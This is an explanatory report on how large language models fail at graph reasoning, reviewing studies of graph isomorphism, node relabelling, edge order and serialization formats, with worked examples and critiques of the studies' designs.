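# Graph reasoning failures in large language models: relabelled graphs, hallucinated answers and relational reasoning

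## What is a graph problem for a language model, and what should renaming the nodes leave unchanged?

In mathematics and computer science, a graph is a set of objects, called nodes, and the connections between pairs of them, called edges. Road maps and networks of friends are examples, and Fatemi and Perozzi (2024), in *Talk like a graph*, give the internet as another, with websites as nodes and links as edges. A graph problem asks about the pattern of connections, such as how to get from one node to another or how large a group of mutual friends a network contains. Ordinary programs have long solved such problems. A large language model learns from a great deal of text to continue a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so to give it a graph problem, somebody has to write the graph out as text and put a question after it.

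Researchers began to measure how well this works in 2023. In May, *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced NLGraph, a benchmark of 29,370 problems in eight tasks on randomly generated graphs, and tested models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations on part of it. In October, *Talk like a Graph* (Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi, 2023) introduced GraphQA, asked Google's PaLM models simpler questions, and varied the wording that described each graph. The early scores were low. When asked whether an edge joined two given nodes, PaLM 62B scored below 50% with every wording, while always answering "no" would have scored 54%.

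### Nodes, edges and the usual tasks

A graph is a pair G = (V, E), where V is the set of nodes and E is the set of edges. One example is a ring of four nodes named 0, 1, 2 and 3, with the edges 0-1, 1-2, 2-3 and 0-3. The edges have no direction, so 0-1 and 1-0 are the same edge. Two nodes joined by an edge are neighbours, and a node's degree is the number of its neighbours. Every node in the ring has degree 2.

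A path is a sequence of edges that leads from one node to another. The shortest-path task is to find the path between two nodes with the fewest edges or, if the edges have weights such as distances, the smallest total weight. The ring has two shortest paths from node 0 to node 2, one through node 1 and one through node 3. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) defines the diameter as the longest shortest path between any two nodes, which has length 2 in the ring. Connected components are the separate pieces of a graph. Two nodes belong to the same component when a path joins them, so the whole ring is one component.

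A clique is a group of nodes in which every two are neighbours, and the maximum-clique task is to find the largest one. The ring's largest cliques have two nodes, because no three of its nodes are all neighbours of one another. In graph colouring, the task is to give each node a colour so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour, using as few colours as possible. Two colours are enough for the ring.

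Shortest path, diameter and connected components are polynomial-time tasks, meaning that algorithms exist whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the graph's size. Maximum clique and graph colouring belong with the NP-complete tasks, for which a proposed solution is quick to check but nobody knows a polynomial-time way of finding one. (Strictly, the term covers the yes-or-no versions, such as whether a graph has a clique of ten nodes. Finding the largest clique is at least as hard.)

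Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. Whether a fast method exists is the P versus NP question, still open when Fortnow wrote in December 2026. But the label describes how effort grows in the worst case, and Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that current tools can solve or approximate many practical instances well. Benchmark graphs are also often tiny. A graph of ten nodes has only 1,024 subsets of nodes to try, and NLGraph's largest graphs have 35 nodes. An ordinary program can easily find the largest clique in graphs of that size.

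### The same graph under other names

A serialization is a graph written as text for a model. An edge list gives the edges one after another. An adjacency list gives each node followed by its neighbours. An adjacency matrix is a square table with a 1 in row i, column j if an edge joins nodes i and j, and a 0 otherwise. The table below shows the ring in all three formats, first with its original names and then after a relabelling that turns 0 into 2, 1 into 0, 2 into 3 and 3 into 1.

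| Serialization | Original names | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Edge list | 0-1, 0-3, 1-2, 2-3 | 0-2, 0-3, 1-2, 1-3 |
| Adjacency list | 0: 1, 3; 1: 0, 2; 2: 1, 3; 3: 0, 2 | 0: 2, 3; 1: 2, 3; 2: 0, 1; 3: 0, 1 |
| Adjacency matrix (row by row) | 0101, 1010, 0101, 1010 | 0011, 0011, 1100, 1100 |

*Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure* (Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige, 2026) uses the same ring to illustrate formats and adds the edge index, which is common in graph software. The edge index is a variant of the edge list that puts the first endpoints of all the edges in one row and the second endpoints in another.

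The two columns look quite different, but both describe a ring of four nodes with diameter 2. An answer about the whole graph, such as its diameter, should therefore stay the same under every relabelling. This property is called permutation invariance. If an answer names nodes, each name has to be replaced according to the relabelling, so "the neighbours of node 0 are 1 and 3" becomes "the neighbours of node 2 are 0 and 1". This is called permutation equivariance.

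Two graphs are isomorphic if some renaming of the nodes makes them identical. In symbols, G₁ = (V₁, E₁) and G₂ = (V₂, E₂) are isomorphic if there is a bijection φ from V₁ to V₂ (a one-to-one matching that leaves no node out) such that

(u, v) ∈ E₁ if and only if (φ(u), φ(v)) ∈ E₂.

The "only if" condition rules out extra edges in the second graph. If we match the ring's nodes with those of a four-node graph that has all six possible edges, every edge of the ring corresponds to an edge in the second graph, but two of the second graph's edges are left over, so the graphs are not isomorphic. Graphs with the same number of nodes and edges can also fail to be isomorphic. A ring of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles both have six nodes and six edges, and every node in both has degree 2, but no renaming turns one into the other.

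These definitions let researchers detect some errors without knowing the right answer. If a question has a single right answer, such as the diameter, and a model gives different answers for a graph and its relabelled copy, at least one answer is wrong. Consistent answers can still be wrong, since a model that replied "2" to every question about diameter would be invariant but usually wrong. When a question has several right answers, different answers can all be correct. For example, a model can correctly go from node 0 to node 2 through node 1, then take the other side of the ring after the relabelling.

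### Why graph neural networks have these symmetries

Graph neural networks are neural networks whose designers built both properties in. Such a network takes as input the adjacency matrix A, usually along with some numbers, or features, for each node. Relabelling reorders the rows and columns of A, and in matrix notation the result is PAPᵀ. Here P is a permutation matrix, a table of zeros and ones with a single 1 in every row and every column: it has a 1 in row i, column j when the old node j becomes the new node i. Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns exchanged. For the relabelling above, the rows of P are 0100, 0001, 1000 and 0010, and multiplying out PAPᵀ gives exactly the matrix in the table's right-hand column. Invariance of a function f is then the statement

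f(PAPᵀ) = f(A) for every permutation matrix P,

and for a function F with one row of output per node, equivariance is F(PAPᵀ) = P F(A). (Where nodes have features, the relabelling has to reorder those as well.)

In *Geometric Deep Learning*, Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues (2021) describe the construction that guarantees this. Each layer of the network applies the same function at every node. The function takes in the node's own features and those of its neighbours, and combines the neighbours' features in a way that ignores their order, for instance by adding them up. Suppose nodes 0, 1, 2 and 3 of the ring carry the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a layer replaces each node's number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. Node 0 gets 2 + 4 = 6. After the relabelling, this node is named 2 and its neighbours are named 0 and 1, but the neighbours still carry 2 and 4, so it still gets 6. To produce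 an answer about the whole graph, the network adds up the results over all nodes, which gives 20 under either set of names. Renaming the nodes leaves these results unchanged whatever weights the network learns.

The construction guarantees consistent answers, but they can still be wrong. If every node starts with the same features, a network of this kind cannot distinguish the six-node ring from the two triangles, because every node in both has two identical neighbours. Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2026) note in *Lost in Serialization* that the most common graph networks can fail at tasks as simple as counting cycles.

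### Why a language model does not

A language model produces its answer one token at a time. Herbst and colleagues write this as a probability distribution over the next token, given the task description, the serialized graph and the answer so far. The two edge lists in the table are different strings, so the formula allows the model to treat them differently.

The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, also has a permutation symmetry, which is why Bronstein and colleagues list it next to graph networks. But this symmetry concerns the order of the input tokens, and language models are designed to break it by adding information about each token's position, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" mean different things. Even a model without position information would have learned different internal representations for the tokens "0" and "2", so the symmetry would not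 guarantee the same answer after a relabelling that swaps them.

A language model has to learn any invariance to renaming that it shows. Herbst and colleagues say this is possible in principle, because a large enough network can approximate any continuous invariant function. In practice, the model may learn regularities of the text instead. They give a deliberately extreme example in which the node a question is about always has the highest number. A model can then answer by looking at the last node, and it will score well until somebody shuffles the names.

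Wang and colleagues found signs of a similar shortcut in 2023, in experiments whose default model was OpenAI's text-davinci-003. In their connectivity task, the model must decide whether a path joins two nodes. Performance fell by more than 40% on graphs shaped like chains or separate cliques, and they suspected that the model was judging by how often the prompt mentioned each node. That shortcut would fail on these graphs because the ends of a chain are connected but rarely mentioned, while nodes in two separate cliques are mentioned often even though no path joins them.

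In *Colorful Talks with Graphs*, Zangari, Baghershahi and Medya also see a mismatch between graph problems and models that work on text, and they try to reduce it by changing the prompt. They sort the nodes into classes by their place in the structure, using a variant of the Weisfeiler–Lehman procedure, which repeatedly refines each node's class according to the classes of its neighbours. The prompt then describes each class with a colour word. In the standard procedure, the classes don't depend on the nodes' names, so renaming the nodes doesn't change that part of the description.

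### The three layers of a serialization

Relabelling is one of several ways to change the text without changing the graph. Herbst and colleagues divide a serialization into three layers. The first is the node labels. The second, the computational structure, is the choice of data structure (edge list, adjacency list or matrix) and the order of the edges in it. The third is syntax. The same edge list can be written as plain text, as JSON (a common data format) or as a line of Python code. The number of variants grows fast. With the node names fixed, the ring's four edges can be listed in 24 orders, and each edge can start with either endpoint, which gives 384 edge lists. A graph of 20 nodes has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ relabellings.

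A correct algorithm does the same work under any labels. Breadth-first search, the standard method for finding shortest paths when edges have no weights, visits a node's neighbours, then their unvisited neighbours, and so on. From node 0 of the ring, it reaches 1 and 3, then 2. After the relabelling, it starts from node 2 and reaches 0 and 1, then 3, in the same number of steps. If a model's accuracy drops systematically after a relabelling, the model was probably relying on the names or on their position in the text.

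Changing the data structure is different, because it can make the task itself longer. For a graph with 30 nodes and 60 edges, an adjacency list groups each node's neighbours together, and a search that visits every node reads 120 entries. In a shuffled edge list, a node's neighbours may be anywhere, so each lookup means reading all 60 edges, and 30 lookups require 1,800 reads. The list could be sorted first, but that also takes work and can introduce errors. Even a sorted edge list only partly keeps neighbours together. In the ring's list, for example, node 3 appears in the second and fourth entries. An adjacency matrix has 900 entries, most of them zeros, although checking for a given edge takes a single lookup.

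A model may therefore score lower on matrices than on adjacency lists because matrices require a longer computation, rather than because it is sensitive to the format itself. Fatemi and colleagues found a similar gap in GraphQA. When PaLM 62B was asked to list a node's neighbours and given no worked examples, it scored 53.8% if the text grouped each node's edges together and 19.8% if the text listed node pairs.

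The layers are easy to mix up in an experiment. Renaming only the nodes in the ring's sorted edge list gives 2-0, 2-1, 0-3, 3-1, which is no longer sorted. Herbst and colleagues sort the edges again after each relabelling to isolate the effect of the names.

The syntax used to describe a graph should not change the work needed to solve the problem, though a model trained on a lot of code may do better when the graph looks like code.

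### Three reported failures

This report examines three findings. First, when Thushalika and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B pairs made up of a graph and its own relabelled copy, the models called most of the pairs non-isomorphic. Second, on larger or harder problems, models return answers that look right in form but are impossible, such as a path along an edge that the graph does not have. Some researchers call these answers hallucinations. Third, models lose accuracy when they must relate many items at once, though it is less clear whether the relating or simply the amount of text causes this. Most of the striking figures for all three findings come from models that newer ones have since replaced.

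## Can models recognise the same graph under different node names?

Thushalika and colleagues put two graphs in each prompt and asked three models, from OpenAI, Google and Meta, whether the graphs were isomorphic. The models wrongly called most of the relabelled copies non-isomorphic, but they were right about almost all the non-isomorphic pairs. Renaming the nodes may have confused the models, or they may simply have tended to answer "non-isomorphic". The study cannot fully separate these explanations.

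### Two sets of 400 pairs

The non-isomorphic set has 400 pairs of graphs with 8 to 15 nodes. In 300 pairs, the two graphs differ in their number of nodes, edges, or both, so counting is enough to tell them apart. The other 100 pairs are harder because both graphs have the same number of nodes and edges and the same list of degrees.

In the first version of their paper, Thushalika and colleagues describe the harder pairs as impossible to distinguish with the basic Weisfeiler–Lehman procedure. Matching degrees do not guarantee that the procedure will fail. For example, suppose one tree has a central node with three branches of lengths 1, 1 and 3, and another has a central node with branches of lengths 1, 2 and 2. Both trees have six nodes, with degrees 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. But the central node has two neighbours of degree 1 in the first tree and only one in the second, so the procedure distinguishes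 the trees in its second round.

For the isomorphic set, the researchers generated 400 random connected graphs, 100 each with 5, 10, 15 and 20 nodes, and paired each with a copy whose nodes they had randomly renamed. They wrote every pair in three formats (edge list, edge index and adjacency matrix) and used two prompts. The zero-shot prompt only asked the question. The instructed prompt also defined isomorphism and reminded the model that names should not matter, but asked for only a label as the answer. The temperature was zero, so the model always picked the most likely next token.

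For each condition, the table gives specificity (the percentage of non-isomorphic pairs that the model labelled correctly), followed by sensitivity (the percentage of isomorphic pairs that it labelled correctly).

| Model and prompt | Edge list | Edge index | Adjacency matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, instructed | 99.8 / 11.2 | 98.8 / 16.0 | 91.5 / 18.0 |
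| Gemini 2.5 Flash, zero-shot | 100 / 0.2 | 100 / 0.2 | 100 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, zero-shot | 98.8 / 11.2 | 99.5 / 6.0 | 97.5 / 2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, instructed | 99.0 / 31.5 | 98.2 / 39.2 | 100 / 4.5 |

Gemini had the most extreme results. It was right about every non-isomorphic pair in every format, including the pairs with matching degrees, but across all six conditions it recognised only 2 of 2,400 relabelled pairs as the same graph.

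### A preference for one answer

A program that always answered "non-isomorphic" would have a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 0%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, would be 50%, the same as coin flips. The highest balanced accuracy in the study was (98.2 + 39.2)/2 = 68.7%, for Llama with the instructed prompt and the edge index. GPT-4o-mini reached 57.4% at most, and Gemini never got above 50.1%. Gemini's perfect score on the harder pairs is therefore no evidence that it compared their structures.

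Random guessing would correctly identify about half of the relabelled isomorphic pairs, and every result is significantly below that. The highest sensitivity is 39.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 34.6% to 44.1%. The first version of the paper by Thushalika and colleagues is therefore wrong to state that none of the results on relabelled pairs differ significantly from random guessing. A model that was guessing would split its answers more evenly. A strong lean towards one answer, whatever the question contains, is called a response bias.

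The instructed prompt seems to have changed this bias as well as improving the models' judgement. With adjacency matrices, it raised the share of pairs that GPT-4o-mini called isomorphic from 0.5% to 18% for isomorphic pairs and from 0% to 8.5% for non-isomorphic pairs.

A fairer comparison leaves out pairs of graphs that can be told apart by counting. Across the three formats, GPT-4o-mini with the instructed prompt called 12% of the non-isomorphic pairs with matching degrees isomorphic, compared with about 15% of the truly isomorphic pairs. It could barely tell the two kinds of pair apart when counting didn't help. Llama did better, calling about 1% of these non-isomorphic pairs and 25% of the isomorphic pairs isomorphic, so something in the pairs was affecting its answers.

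The abstract of the paper's first version calls the near-perfect accuracy on non-isomorphic pairs "illusory" and attributes it to patterns in the text. The conclusion suggests a limitation in the models' architecture that better prompts would not remove. The revised version has a more cautious abstract and reports specificity, sensitivity and balanced accuracy.

I would keep the word "illusory" for the accuracy figure, since a constant answer could have earned it.

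The claim about architecture is harder to defend, because Llama's sensitivity with the edge index rose from 6% to 39.2% when only the prompt changed. Thushalika and colleagues also write in their limitations section that the experiments cannot determine the cause of the failures.

### Why the study does not isolate relabelling

The most important control missing from Thushalika and colleagues' tests is a pair (G, G), a graph and an exact copy with the same node names. If a model called 95% of exact copies isomorphic but only 10% of relabelled copies, the new names, or the changes they make to the text, would be the likely cause of the errors. If it also called only 10% of exact copies isomorphic, relabelling would explain few of the errors. Without this control, the results fit either case.

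A few of the relabelled graphs may be exact copies of the originals, because some renamings of a symmetrical graph produce the same edges. For a ring of four nodes, 8 of the 24 possible renamings do this. The researchers did not control for symmetry. Such copies can occur occasionally with 5-node graphs and almost never with random 20-node graphs.

The isomorphic and non-isomorphic sets also differ in how the researchers generated them and in graph size. Half of the isomorphic pairs have 5 or 20 nodes, sizes that never occur in the non-isomorphic set. A model that called every pair of 5-node graphs isomorphic and every larger pair non-isomorphic would have a sensitivity of 25%, a specificity of 100% and a balanced accuracy of 62.5% without comparing any edges. Llama's best result is only about six points higher. Nothing suggests that Llama used this rule, but the design does not rule it out.

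The models also had to answer with only a label, which left no room for written working. A person trying to recognise a relabelled graph would probably write down each node's degree, try to match some nodes, and go back when an edge didn't fit. The models' scores therefore reflect quick judgements, and the same models might have done better with a chain of thought.

Limited effort could even produce the lean towards "non-isomorphic". A "yes" depends on finding a way to match the nodes, so a model that searches briefly and finds nothing may settle on "no". *GraphNIAH* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over long descriptions of real-world graphs, reports a similar pattern in a task with only one graph, where the model must decide whether one node can be reached from another. At low reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was right in 100% of cases where the answer was "no" but only 32% where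 it was "yes". In a separate experiment with components of four sizes, its accuracy on the "yes" cases ranged from 7% to 32%. A bias towards "no" can therefore arise without a relabelled copy, and in a much newer model than those Thushalika and colleagues tested.

### An earlier test, IsoBench

The first version of the isomorphism study contains the statement that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had systematically tested language models on this problem. There was in fact a smaller test from 2024, which the revised version cites. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *IsoBench*, compared how models handle the same problem as an image and as text, and graph isomorphism was one of their ten tasks. (The "Iso" in the name refers to equivalent ways of presenting a problem.)

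The isomorphism task has 128 pairs of graphs. For 64 of them, Fu and colleagues paired a graph with a randomly relabelled copy. For the other 64, they sampled two graphs separately, with matching node and edge counts. Counting nodes or edges therefore doesn't help, but comparing node degrees often would, since two random graphs with the same number of edges can easily have different degrees. Giving the same answer every time scores exactly 50%.

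Seven models read the graphs both as adjacency matrices and as verbal descriptions, and the 14 text results range from 36.7% to 62.5%. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, with 62.5% on matrices, and got 57.0% on descriptions. Claude 3 Opus scored 50.0% and 53.1%. With only 128 pairs, a score has to be about nine points away from 50% to be unlikely by chance, so only GPT-4 Turbo's 62.5% is clearly better than guessing. Gemini 1.0 Pro's 36.7% is clearly worse.

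Seven of the 14 results are exactly 50.0%. Random guessing would get exactly 64 of 128 pairs right only about 7% of the time, so most of these models probably gave the same answer to every pair. Fu and colleagues noticed such "default answers" across their benchmark, especially in open models. They published only overall accuracy for the isomorphism task, so readers can't tell which answer a model gave more often.

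Some models did well on another graph task, deciding whether a path joins two nodes. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.1% and Claude 3 Opus 94.5% when the graphs were described in words. This task requires following edges within one graph, whereas isomorphism requires comparing two whole graphs without help from the node names. These scores date from early 2024, and newer models have since replaced all seven models tested.

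### Asking for the mapping

A model can answer a yes-or-no question correctly by guessing or by always giving the same answer. A better test asks the model to show which node in one graph corresponds to which node in the other. A short program can then check whether this mapping proves that the graphs are isomorphic. The program first checks that the mapping uses every node in both graphs exactly once. Then it uses the mapping to rename the endpoints of each edge in the first graph and looks for the renamed edge in the second. If every renamed edge is there and the graphs have the same number of edges, they are isomorphic.

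Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *G1*, include such a task in Erdős, their collection of 50 kinds of graph problem. Their example has two graphs with seven nodes and nine edges:

- First graph: 0-3, 0-4, 0-6, 1-4, 1-5, 1-6, 2-3, 2-4, 3-5
- Second graph: 100-101, 100-106, 101-102, 101-105, 102-103, 102-104, 103-105, 103-106, 104-106

One way to solve it is to start with the degrees. Nodes 0, 1, 3 and 4 have degree 3 in the first graph, and nodes 101, 102, 103 and 106 have degree 3 in the second. The edges among these nodes form a chain in both graphs: 3-0-4-1 and 101-102-103-106. Lining up the chains gives 3→101, 0→102, 4→103 and 1→106. Each remaining node then has only one possible match. Node 2 is a neighbour of 3 and 4, so it must match 105, the remaining neighbour of both 101 and 103. In the same way, 5 matches 100 and 6 matches 104.

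We can check the answer by translating the first graph's nine edges into the second graph's node names. Edge 0-3 becomes 102-101 and edge 0-4 becomes 102-103. Both are in the second graph, as are the other seven translated edges. Matching the chains in the opposite direction also works, so the problem has two correct answers, and a grader that accepted only one stored answer would mark the other wrong. Guo and colleagues use a program to verify answers to problems with several solutions.

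There are 5,040 ways to match seven nodes with seven others, so a random mapping has a 1 in 2,520 chance of being right, compared with 1 in 2 for a random yes or no. The task also tells the model that the graphs are isomorphic, so a preference for answering yes or no can't help or hurt it. Wrong answers also show how close the model came. If a model swaps nodes 5 and 6 in the solution above, seven of the nine edges still fit. That is a much smaller error than a mapping that ignores the structure, although a simple score would count both as failures.

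Non-isomorphic graphs have no node mapping that preserves their edges. For those pairs, a model could instead output a property that differs between the graphs and that a program can count. For example, a ring of six nodes and two separate triangles have the same degrees, but the ring contains no triangles.

On this task, GPT-4o-mini scored 0%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model with access to tools, scored about 4%, although it averaged 64.9% over all 50 tasks. G1-7B, a small model that Guo and colleagues had trained on these kinds of problems, scored 12%. The task was so hard for the base models that their training attempts often contained no correct answer to learn from.

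These low scores are better evidence of difficulty than the yes-or-no results, but the new names may not be the cause. The graphs in Erdős have up to 35 nodes, and one misplaced node can make an otherwise correct mapping wrong. The sample for o3-mini also seems to have been small. Many of the OpenAI models' scores on other tasks are fractions such as 73.68% (14 out of 19), which suggests about 20 problems per task. A score of 4% may therefore mean a single correct answer.

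o3-mini dates from early 2025, and newer models have long since replaced it. There appears to be no published isomorphism or node-mapping score for the leading reasoning models of late 2026, so how well they recognise a relabelled graph remains unknown.

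## Do answers to other graph questions change with labels, edge order or format?

Answers to other graph questions also change with labels, edge order and format, but the size of the change varies widely. Rearranging the text of a graph can eliminate most of a model's accuracy on one task and have no effect on another. Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi reported in 2023 that scores depended on the format and the node names. Herbst and colleagues later varied the names, edge order and syntax separately, which makes the effect of each easier to see.

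The study used 49 of the 50 kinds of problem in Erdős, leaving out the node-mapping task, with 100 graphs for each. It tested six models, in three pairs. Qwen2.5 3B and 7B are small general-purpose models. G1 3B and 7B are Qwen models with further training on Erdős problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B and 120B are larger reasoning models from 2025 without special training on graphs. On the original problems, the Qwen2.5 models got 24% and 34% right, the G1 models 63% and 69%, and gpt-oss-120B 88%. With all the variations, the study took more than 1.5 million model runs, at temperature zero.

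### Two measures of the effect of new names

Herbst and colleagues tested the effect of node labels by relabelling every graph in ten random ways and sorting the edges again each time. They measured the change in mean accuracy, which is a model's average score on the relabelled copies minus its score on the originals. For tasks with numerical answers, they also measured the spread of a model's answers to the same graph. The spread is the largest answer minus the smallest across the ten copies, divided by the range of answers in that task. They averaged it over all the graphs.

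Suppose the answers in a diameter task range from 1 to 11, and one graph has diameter 6. A model that answers 6 for eight of ten copies, 5 for one and 7 for one has a spread of (7 − 5)/10 = 0.2. A model that answers 6 nine times and 11 once is right more often, but its spread is (11 − 6)/10 = 0.5.

Mean accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. If a model solves one graph only with the original names and another only with the new names, its mean accuracy is 50% with either set of names, although both results have changed. *InvariantBench* (Wasi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,200 general reasoning problems, each written in four equivalent forms. The accuracy of strong models fell by only 1–5% when the form changed, but the best systems were fully consistent on just over 48% of problems, most models on less than 5%, and humans on more than 98%. These figures don't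 measure consistency on graphs, but they show why a small change in average accuracy is weak evidence of invariance.

The G1 models generally did worse than the Qwen models on the first measure and better on the second. Relabelling lowered their accuracy more on some tasks, but their answers to the ten copies were closer together. (Herbst and colleagues show these results as charts, so the directions are clearer than the exact sizes.)

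Part of the explanation is that the Qwen models started with low accuracy. A model that solves 10% of the problems in a task can lose at most 10 percentage points, so one that starts at 85% can have a much larger drop and still be more accurate.

The change in accuracy compares the relabelled copies with the originals, whose names follow the same conventions as G1's training data, while the spread compares the relabelled copies with one another. If the original names contain a useful pattern, all ten copies have lost it, so accuracy can fall without the answers differing between copies.

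The first comparison changes the edge order as well as the labels, because the originals list edges in the order of a breadth-first search and the relabelled copies list them in sorted order. But sorting the edges without renaming the nodes left scores close to those on the originals, so the order probably explains little of the change.

Herbst and colleagues conclude that G1's smaller spread mostly reflects better reasoning, because the spread tended to be small where accuracy was high. On some of the hardest tasks, however, G1's answers became more consistent without becoming much more accurate. A model could achieve this by giving a typical answer for each kind of question.

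### A shortcut in the bipartite graphs

Bipartite matching is the clearest example of a pattern in the original names. In a bipartite graph, the nodes are split into two sides, such as workers and jobs, and every edge joins a node on one side to a node on the other, such as a worker to a job they can do. A matching is a set of edges that share no nodes, and the task is to find the largest one. In Erdős's original names, one side always comes first, so x workers would be nodes 1 to x and the jobs would have higher numbers.

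In a graph with three workers (1, 2 and 3), three jobs (4, 5 and 6) and the edges 1-4, 1-5, 2-4 and 3-6, the largest matching is 1-5, 2-4 and 3-6. Every edge lists the worker first and the job second, so a model can avoid conflicts by never using a number twice in the same position, without working out which nodes are on which side.

If the workers are renamed 4, 1 and 6 and the jobs 2, 5 and 3, the sorted edge list becomes 1-2, 2-4, 3-6, 4-5. No number repeats in the first position or in the second, so the same rule accepts all four edges. But 1-2 and 2-4 share node 2, and the largest matching still has three edges.

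This rule is only an illustration. G1's performance on this task dropped after relabelling, so Herbst and colleagues suggest that training taught it some shortcut based on the original numbering. Their experiments with edge order support the idea. With the original names, G1-7B solved 70.0% of the matching problems when the adjacency lists were sorted, but only 7.9% when they were shuffled.

Extra searching can't easily explain this drop, because even a shuffled adjacency list keeps each node's neighbours together. But shuffling mixes the graph's two sides, which the sorted text lists one after the other. gpt-oss-120B solved 92.6% of the problems with shuffled adjacency lists, so the lists still contained the information needed to solve them. G1-7B's score on the original problems therefore overstates how well it can find matchings in general.

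### Why shuffled edges make the task longer

The effect of shuffling an edge list is harder to interpret. The table below gives some of the accuracies (in per cent) that Herbst and colleagues report with edges grouped by their first node and with edges in random order. All the graphs keep their original node names.

| Task | G1-7B, grouped | G1-7B, shuffled | gpt-oss-120B, grouped | gpt-oss-120B, shuffled |
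|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of a node | 96.7 | 87.7 | 98.0 | 97.9 |
| Topological sort | 73.4 | 74.3 | 98.1 | 96.5 |
| Maximum-weight matching | 42.0 | 25.4 | 95.0 | 94.0 |
| Maximal independent set | 77.8 | 44.1 | 98.9 | 97.0 |
| Bipartite matching | 78.4 | 7.9 | 95.6 | 69.7 |
| Maximum flow | 10.7 | 9.1 | 80.8 | 44.6 |

(A topological sort puts the nodes of a directed graph in an order in which every edge points forward. A maximal independent set is a group of nodes with no edges between them, to which no other node can be added. Maximum flow is the most that can pass from one node to another when each edge has a limited capacity.)

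Shuffling an edge list scatters each node's neighbours, so a full search of the earlier 30-node graph took 1,800 reads, compared with 120 for an adjacency list. A model that misread one entry in 1,000 would get through 120 reads without a mistake 89% of the time, but through 1,800 reads only about 17% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, because a transformer doesn't literally read entries one by one. But a model could apply the same correct method to both formats and still make more mistakes on the shuffled list, so a lower score there is not purely a failure of invariance.

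G1-7B's results on shortest paths fit this explanation. With edge lists, it scored 74.0% when the edges were sorted and 49.0% when they were shuffled. With adjacency lists, which keep each node's neighbours together in either order, it scored 72.0% when sorted and 69.8% when shuffled. Most of the loss with edge lists therefore seems to come from neighbours being scattered through the list rather than from an unfamiliar order.

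gpt-oss-120B coped with the extra work on most tasks, but not on all of them. Its accuracy on maximum flow fell by 36 points, and on bipartite matching by 26.

Writing each edge in both directions puts all of a node's neighbours together in a sorted edge list but doubles the list's length. When Herbst and colleagues did this, G1-7B's accuracy at counting edges fell from 96.4% to 16.7%, even though the prompt stated that each edge appeared twice. The model was probably counting the listed pairs without halving the total. gpt-oss-120B's accuracy fell less, from 89.9% to 83.7%.

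### Matrices, code and file formats

Adjacency matrices often lowered accuracy greatly. With matrices, G1-7B solved 22.0% of shortest-path problems and 10.0% of edge-counting problems. gpt-oss-120B counted edges correctly in 68.0% of the matrices, compared with 90.0% of the original edge lists. Herbst and colleagues suspect that the many zeros distract the models. Reading a matrix also takes more work, so the format alone may not explain these losses.

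To test the effect of syntax, they kept the edge-list structure and wrote the graphs in four ways: the original wording, JSON, and Python code for two graph libraries, NetworkX and PyTorch Geometric (PyG). For each task, they calculated the standard deviation of a model's four scores, then averaged these deviations over all tasks.

| Model | Average standard deviation across the four formats (points) |
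|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.98 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.86 |
| G1 3B | 9.69 |
| G1 7B | 10.51 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 5.41 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 3.45 |

G1-7B did best on 28 of the 49 tasks with the original wording, which is the format it was trained on. Qwen-7B did best with JSON on 24 tasks. gpt-oss-120B averaged 88% in every format except PyG.

PyG also accounts for most of the variation in the G1 models' scores. If three formats had equal scores and a fourth scored 21 to 24 points lower, depending on the formula used for standard deviation, the standard deviation would be about 10.5. G1-7B's accuracy on degree centrality (a node's degree divided by the largest possible degree) fell from 98% in the original wording to 40% in PyG.

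PyG code stores a graph as an edge index, which lists the first endpoint of each edge in one row and the second endpoint in another. To find a neighbour, a model has to locate a node in the first row and count to the same position in the second. Herbst and colleagues give this as a likely reason for the low scores. If they are right, the figure of 10.51 overstates G1-7B's sensitivity to syntax alone, because PyG also makes the search harder.

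### Edge orders that help

A graph problem may be easier for a model when the edges are listed in a well-chosen order rather than a random one. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Graph Descriptive Order Affect Solving Graph Problems with LLMs?*, mainly on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They compared randomly ordered edge lists with lists in the orders that breadth-first and depth-first searches produce. A depth-first search follows one trail as far as it can before turning back. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, over five styles of prompt.

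| Task | Random order | Breadth-first order | Depth-first order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 78.4 | 89.4 | 85.2 |
| Cycle detection | 64.5 | 72.7 | 67.9 |
| Shortest path | 30.1 | 51.3 | 45.4 |
| Hamilton path | 31.5 | 42.9 | 52.4 |
| Topological sort | 46.9 | 55.4 | 63.2 |

Ge and colleagues report the gains as relative percentages, so the rise of about 8 points in cycle detection appears as 12.73%. They tried two more orders based on PageRank, a measure of a node's importance, and both also beat the random order on every task.

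Some of these orders may reveal part of the answer. A Hamilton path visits every node exactly once, and a depth-first search of a suitable graph can list long stretches of such a path in sequence. The largest gains on the Hamilton path task did come from depth-first order.

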